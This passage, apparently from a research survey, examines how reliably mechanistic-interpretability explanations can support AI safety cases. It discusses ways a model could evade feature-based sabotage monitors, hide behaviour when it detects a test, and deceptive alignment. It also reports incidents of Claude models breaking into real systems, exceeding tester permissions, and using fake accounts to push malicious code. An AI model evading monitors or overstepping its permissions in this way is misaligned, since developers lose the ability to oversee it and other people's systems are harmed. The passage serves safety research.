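The true average is then at least 0.942, with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, since every check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee's solution is to divide the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, with a share of 6/(π²n²) for stopping after n tests. These shares add up to 1. For n = 2,000, the permitted chance of error is about 0.0000000076, and the margin becomes

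√(ln(2/0.0000000076) / 4,000) = √(19.4 / 4,000) ≈ 0.070

The lower limit falls to 0.902. A more elaborate method exploits how little the scores vary. It gives a margin of about 0.005 and a lower limit of 0.966, and still allows the researcher to stop at any time. With that method, 357 tests were enough to establish an average of at least 0.95.

These margins cover only sampling error. Miller and colleagues raised the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit from 87% to nearly 150% by changing what they ablated, a shift more than 100 times larger than a margin of 0.005. Asiaee's score counts anything above 1 as 1, so it would record a result like 150% as 100%. A circuit of just three heads averaged 0.964, so the test hardly distinguishes a three-head account from a 13-head one.

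Results also depend on the choice of intervention. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits by replacing some of their internal values with values from another image. The best version agreed with the original network on 99.0% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention, and says the intervals can't show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

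### Requiring every step to match

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, proposed four axioms that an explanation should satisfy on all but a small share of inputs:

1. Running the explanation from the start gives the same internal state as the network after every step.
2. Each step of the explanation, given the network's own state before that step, gives the network's next state.
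3. Replacing the network's first steps with those of the explanation leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

The first and third axioms catch errors that build up over several steps.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that takes a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" and determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were 32 possible choices. In their account, the network first identifies the clauses. Then 34 hidden units check the formula against different sets of choices, and the network outputs yes if any of these units is active.

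The 34 units have two descriptions. In the simple description, a unit is active if any choice in its set satisfies the formula. The detailed description uses decision trees, which allow some choices to make a unit less active. The table gives 95% upper limits on how often each description was wrong.

| | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one hidden unit | 30.9% | 18.2% |
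| Wrong about the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who checked only the answers would have preferred the simple version, although it describes the hidden units less accurately.

Whether an explanation satisfies the axioms depends on which internal states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues also checked the Clock account of a modular addition network. The account matched perfectly when they treated two states at the second step as equal if they had the same effects later in the network, but it failed completely when they compared the values to one decimal place. The first definition is so lenient that checking internal states adds little to checking outputs.

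The axioms also involve only states that arise on real inputs, so the larger-of-two account of the XOR difference network would pass all four.

### Naming the assumptions

More data can't fix an error that comes from an unstated assumption. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend stating assumptions in three terms from causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Researchers would name the estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the class of interventions they are considering, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations their evidence can't tell apart). For example, ablation can't distinguish the sum account of the XOR difference network from the larger-of-two account, so it leaves both in the same equivalence class.

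They also sort evidence into three levels, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
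| On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the change is fully specified, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, whereas doctors in a medical trial can't return a patient to the same starting state and try a different treatment. It is much harder to show that the change affects only the intended concept.

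Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited published papers for assumptions of this kind. They first examined ten papers, chosen to cover four research approaches, with a single person judging each one. A second audit covered 30 papers and used two people who worked independently. Both audits had four criteria:

- whether the abstract makes a causal claim, and on what basis
- whether the paper states the assumptions that the claim needs
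- whether it includes a test that could show the claim to be false
- whether it treats a score, such as faithfulness, as proof of a causal claim without stating those assumptions

| | Ten papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Section devoted to the assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Score used in place of assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 to 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved |

Six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions in part. None included a full test of whether its claim was false, and three included a partial one.

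The finding of zero out of 30 is much weaker than it looks, because the two judges saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. They could not have found a section on assumptions in the main text. Only the audit of ten papers covered the main text, and Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and say that the results don't estimate how common the problem is. The audit supports the more modest conclusion that several of the field's best-known papers left readers to work out the assumptions for themselves.

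Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that intervening on the circuit doesn't activate parallel pathways. GPT-2's backup heads violate this assumption, so stating it would have pointed readers to a weakness.

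Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose checking papers continuously after publication. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and turn the recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their main example is the dispute over permutation networks. Running every method on a baseline, one of their suggested guidelines, would have exposed the weakness of the coset interventions but would not have revealed the complete sets of units.

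### The case against fixed rules

There is no agreed set of correct explanations on which to calibrate a rule. The two compiled networks passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, which shows that the tests can accept a correct explanation of a tidy network. All four circuits from trained networks failed the equivalence test, but without a known answer we can't tell how much of that is due to incomplete circuits and how much to an overly strict test. Lan and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet agree on good standards, and want guidelines to set minimum requirements rather than certify a study as correct.

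A standard can be a set of conditions instead of a numerical threshold. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. These conditions avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but the coset account arguably met all four.

The objection that baselines and error bars take too much compute is weaker for some methods than for others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several baselines need at most one run of the network, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. But researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each randomized network, so a test with 20 randomized networks would take about 21 times as much training as the original study.

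Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work. For example, one improvement to Chan and colleagues' account of the parentheses network came from inspecting plots rather than a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language, but authors could exploit this exemption by dropping the word "causal" and still writing about circuits that "perform" a task.

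Authors might also satisfy a disclosure rule with boilerplate. Lin and Liu would rely on reviewers to recognize it, but their audit suggests that reviewers would apply the rule unevenly. Their two judges used the same written criteria but agreed in only 57% of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

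## What a safety case would need from an explanation

How strictly an explanation should be tested depends on how people plan to use it. The most demanding use researchers have proposed is in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write similar documents.

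### How a safety case fits together

The writers start with a claim about the whole system, such as that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe over the next year. They split it into narrower claims, and keep splitting until they have evidence for each one. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it.
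- Control: the measures around the model would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisors judge that the system is safe.

An explanation of a model's weights could be the main argument that the model is trustworthy. For example, the developer might claim to know the model's mechanisms well enough to say that none of them produces deception. An explanation could also have a smaller role in an inability or control argument. An inability argument has to assume that the model isn't hiding skills during tests, and an explanation might help show this. In a control argument, developers might use an explanation to choose which activations to monitor.

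A recent example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Its argument has eight main claims, none of which is a claim to understand how the models work. One is that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. The support for this claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the details of how these models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour.

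Evidence can be useful in a safety case without being very reliable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and gives it a test that aligned models always pass. If one misaligned model in ten also passes, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. Lowering it to about one in 9,000 would require a test that only one misaligned model in 1,000 passes. An explanation too unreliable to be the main argument may therefore still be worth including as supporting evidence.

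Developers have found that they can't rely on any one kind of argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The usual plan had been to use capability, alignment and control as three independent arguments for safety. Bowman found that plan inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

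### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

The most detailed attempt to make interpretability the main argument of a safety case is Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), which is now several years old. It describes how Anthropic might argue for deploying a model at AI Safety Level 4, the company's category for models that could help cause a catastrophe or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The main worry was sabotage, in which a capable model deliberately undermines its own tests or monitoring. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on control, and the last on whether training rewards deception.

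The interpretability sketch works roughly as follows.

1. Use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to break the model's activations into features.
2. Pick out the "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
3. Watch these features whenever anyone uses the model. If they activate more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
4. Alter the features that represent whether the model believes it is in a test, and check whether its behaviour changes.
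5. Check the tools with a game in which one team builds models with hidden misalignment and another tries to detect it.

The third step works only if the model can't commit sabotage without activating a feature on the list. This claim covers every possible route to sabotage, so it is much stronger than the claim that the listed features represent what their labels say. If the autoencoder missed one way of representing a harmful plan, the model could carry out a plan represented that way without triggering the monitor.

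The rule also requires that the features almost never activate on harmless text. If a model produces a billion outputs and a "handful" is five, the features can raise at most five false alarms, or one per 200 million outputs. A feature that stayed inactive on 99.9% of harmless outputs would activate a million times. Grosse acknowledges that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from benign ones.

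It isn't obvious how to find features this rare. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that researchers usually label a feature by looking at passages that activate it, and a feature of high concern has almost no such passages in ordinary use. Models built to be misaligned would supply some, but a naturally misaligned model may use different features.

The detection game has a similar weakness, which Grosse also acknowledges. High reliability would take many games to establish. If the testers detect 60 out of 60 misaligned models, they can be 95% confident that their tools catch at least 95% of such models. To establish a rate of 99.9% with the same confidence, they would have to detect about 3,000 in a row.

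Two more conditions concern the model's ability to evade the monitor. Developers must not use the monitored features as a training objective, because training might then teach the model to hide them. The model must also be unable to manipulate its own activations without such training. Grosse considers that ability well beyond what is plausible, but adds that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and it isn't clear how. One reader suggested training models to manipulate their activations and seeing how quickly they learn. Fast learning could show that the skill is easy, but a model's failure to learn it would be weaker evidence about more capable models.

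Grosse concluded that none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage. The interpretability sketch is still useful because it shows how much has to be true before a monitor's failure to flag anything counts as strong evidence of safety.

### What a 99.9% match leaves out

An account that gives the same output as a model on 99.9% of inputs is wrong about 1,000 inputs in every million. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs could be among those 1,000. Correcting the account for that failure would raise its score only from 99.9% to 99.9001%.

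The alternative is to look for the failure directly by running the model on random inputs. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of one in a million, n is about 2,996,000. A million clean trials would not be enough, since a failure with that rate would have a 37% chance of never appearing. If one failure did appear, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total to establish the same limit. These figures also assume that someone recognizes every failure. If reviewers miss half of them, the required number of trials doubles.

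Running three million trials is feasible for many models, but testing soon becomes impossible if the harm is so serious that it must be unlikely to happen even once. Suppose people will use a model N times and the developer will accept a total probability q of a catastrophe. The failure rate can then be at most q/N, and establishing this takes about 3N/q clean trials. If q is 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean trials for every time the model will be used.

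An explanation could reduce the testing a safety case needs by ruling out failures on inputs that nobody has sampled. For example, suppose that, according to an explanation, a model can leak a password only when a certain hidden unit is active, and the unit is active on one input in 1,000. Developers could then test only inputs that activate the unit. After 3,000 trials without a leak, they could be 95% confident that the model leaks on at most one in 1,000 of those inputs, or one in a million inputs overall. Random sampling would need 1,000 times as many trials to support the same conclusion.

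The saving depends entirely on the word "only". The overall failure rate is at most

r·c + m

where r is the share of inputs that activate the unit, c is the failure rate on those inputs, and m is the share of inputs on which the model leaks without the unit. If the evidence for the account is a 99.9% match on sampled inputs, m could be as high as one in 1,000, which makes the first term irrelevant. Developers could lower the limit on m by comparing the account with the model on three million random inputs, but those runs would already have established the failure rate without an explanation.

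An explanation therefore adds to random testing only if some of its support comes from another source, such as reading the weights, intervening on states that no sampled input produces, or a compact proof. Counting every mismatch between the explanation and the model as a possible catastrophe is arguably too pessimistic for ordinary approximation errors, most of which may be harmless. But researchers can't assume mismatches are harmless if the worry is a model that hides its dangerous behaviour, because they are then most likely to be wrong about the inputs that matter.

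A failure rate also means little without a description of the inputs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the models might have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no more incidents of similar severity, so the rate for that search was four in 481 million, or about one per 120 million.

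In a separate UK AI Security Institute test with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The three rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and the severity of the actions differ. But a developer who quoted only the lowest rate would give a very misleading picture of what happens when a model has a hacking task and internet access.

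### Different claims need different matches

A good average match between an account and a model is enough to support a claim about the model's average performance, but other claims need more than that. Suppose an account gives the right answer on 97% of inputs and agrees with the model on 99.9% of them. The model must then be right on at least 96.9%, provided that the inputs in use resemble those in the comparison.

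| Claim in the safety case | What the account has to get right | Is a 99.9% match on sampled inputs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is at least 96% accurate on average | The answers to typical inputs | Yes, if the account is at least 96.1% accurate |
| The model fails at most once in a million inputs | All but one input in a million | No, it is 1,000 times too coarse |
| The model has no mechanism for deception | Every part of the model that could contain one | No, because an unused mechanism doesn't affect the match |
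| No permitted input leads to a dangerous output | Every input, to within the safety margin | No, because one exception is enough |

A claim that a mechanism is absent depends on what could fit in the parts of the model that remain unexplained. Explaining 99.9% of the weights in a model with 100 billion leaves 100 million unexplained. GPT-2 small, which can write passable sentences and solve the indirect-object task, has about 124 million in total. A rule such as "behave badly if the prompt contains this phrase" would need far fewer weights.

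Friedman and colleagues' brackets experiment showed that explaining 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations has the same problem. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger may have no variance until the trigger appears.

The last claim in the table depends on the account's error on each input, so the average error is irrelevant. If a model's safe output scores two points higher than its dangerous one on some input, the account's error in that difference must be less than two points. The permitted error may be large on most inputs and tiny on a few.

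How strong the evidence must be also depends on whether people can undo the harm. If a model writes faulty code, a reviewer may catch it, and the developer can fix the model after the first few cases. The safety case then has to show that monitoring will work in time. Anthropic's August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which seems right, because the developer needs nearly all of the evidence in advance only when the threat is irreversible.

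### When the model can recognize a test

Sampling works only if the model behaves in trials as it does in real use. Suppose a model fails only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects 99% of tests. Three million clean trials then provide only as much evidence as 30,000 undetected ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate in real use rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model detects every test, clean trials put no limit on that rate, however many are run.

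Barez and colleagues cite deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, as a failure that standard behavioural safety measures don't handle reliably. This difficulty already arises in practice. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training or greater awareness of being evaluated would explain the improvement, so evidence about the models' internal states would be valuable even if it explained nothing else about them.

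Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, can help researchers check whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test. If they suppress the model's representation of being in a test and it still behaves well, the good behaviour is less likely to be an act. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on this with a Claude Sonnet model and says that simple steering did better than more complex methods.

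A safety case that relies on a steering vector to remove a model's belief that it is in a test requires a much narrower explanation than a full account of the weights, but it still needs good evidence that the vector removes that belief. If the vector removes only the model's tendency to mention the belief, the model may keep behaving well because it still thinks it is in a test. Steering can also damage a model so badly that it loses the ability to misbehave. Comparing the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length would help to detect such damage.

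### A test of models, or one signal among several

The best-known case for giving interpretability a central role is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that external behaviour is unreliable evidence about a model that may be deceptive, and compared relying on it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and expected such scans to become a key part of testing models at AI Safety Level 4.

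Amodei's evidence at the time was encouraging but limited. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million might be at most about 3% of the total. A list that may be missing 97% or more of a model's features can't show that the model lacks a dangerous one, particularly because rarely used features are harder to find than common ones.

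Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Reaching it would make models safer, but a safety case that relies mainly on interpretability would need it to detect more than most problems, including those that a capable model has reason to conceal.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Critics of behavioural tests are right that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but he thinks they hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and they offer no good way to prove a negative. Researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed one, and nobody knows whether ruling one out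 would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One commenter on the post proposed avoiding this problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understood. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. The missing 0.1% could hide a danger in the original model, but leaving it out would mostly make the model less capable. The proposal requires researchers to understand the part they keep completely, however. According to one reply, which cited the causal scrubbing results, existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they addressed. According to another, 99.9% would include a long tail of minor rules, which might combine in dangerous ways even if each made sense separately.

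Nanda instead proposes a portfolio of imperfect methods, in which interpretability supplies a signal that differs from the others. How much this helps depends on how often the methods miss the same models. If a behavioural test and an internal monitor each miss 10% of misaligned models independently, together they miss 1%. If half of each method's misses come from a trick that defeats both, together they miss more than 5%. A developer who puts both in a safety case therefore needs evidence about how often they fail together, which takes many more examples of misaligned models than measuring each failure rate alone.

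Not every method in the portfolio has to explain the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe can be good at detecting harmful behaviour even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Its developers have to measure how often it misses harmful behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. They don't have to show that it is faithful to the model's algorithm, although if they don't know why it works, it will be harder to predict when it will stop working.

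The major interpretability teams have since moved in this direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described its change from ambitious reverse-engineering to direct work on safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work that should affect safety within about 18 months.

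Part of the reason is that other sources of evidence are getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team finds these tools useful but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

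That assessment is closer to Nanda's position than to Amodei's hope for a brain scan. Amodei could still be right, since he gave interpretability five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models. But a developer writing a safety case now has to use the tools that exist, and the people who build them at Anthropic don't recommend relying on them alone.

### What METR's review rested on

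The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. For the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected the argument to depend on most. This is a sensible way to review a safety case, because one false assumption can undermine a lot of good evidence.

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's reviewers called their assessment of this argument relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

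Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

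In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing response to a staff survey as a "no". In both reviews, the conclusion held because a separate argument from inability supported it.

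An inability argument requires little from an explanation, which makes it convenient while interpretability is immature. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, and it depends on tests that reveal what a model can do. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. An explanation that helped rule out hidden capabilities would strengthen the argument that METR found most convincing, and it might be easier to produce than one that ruled out bad intentions.

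### No agreed number

No AI developer or regulator appears to have set a numerical standard for how closely an explanation must match a model before a safety case can rely on it. Anthropic states its overall conclusions on a verbal scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore safety-case-style documents and estimates of remaining risk.

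The few published figures don't specify how much of a model's weights, activations or behaviour an explanation has to account for. Grosse's "handful" limits how often a warning feature may activate. Nanda tentatively suggested in a footnote that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but that is a standard for a whole set of safeguards. An explanation with a 99.9% match on sampled inputs would not by itself provide a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

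Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should not yet mandate interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed instead requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would at least let outsiders see which claims in a safety case depend on an explanation, and what evidence the developer has for that explanation.
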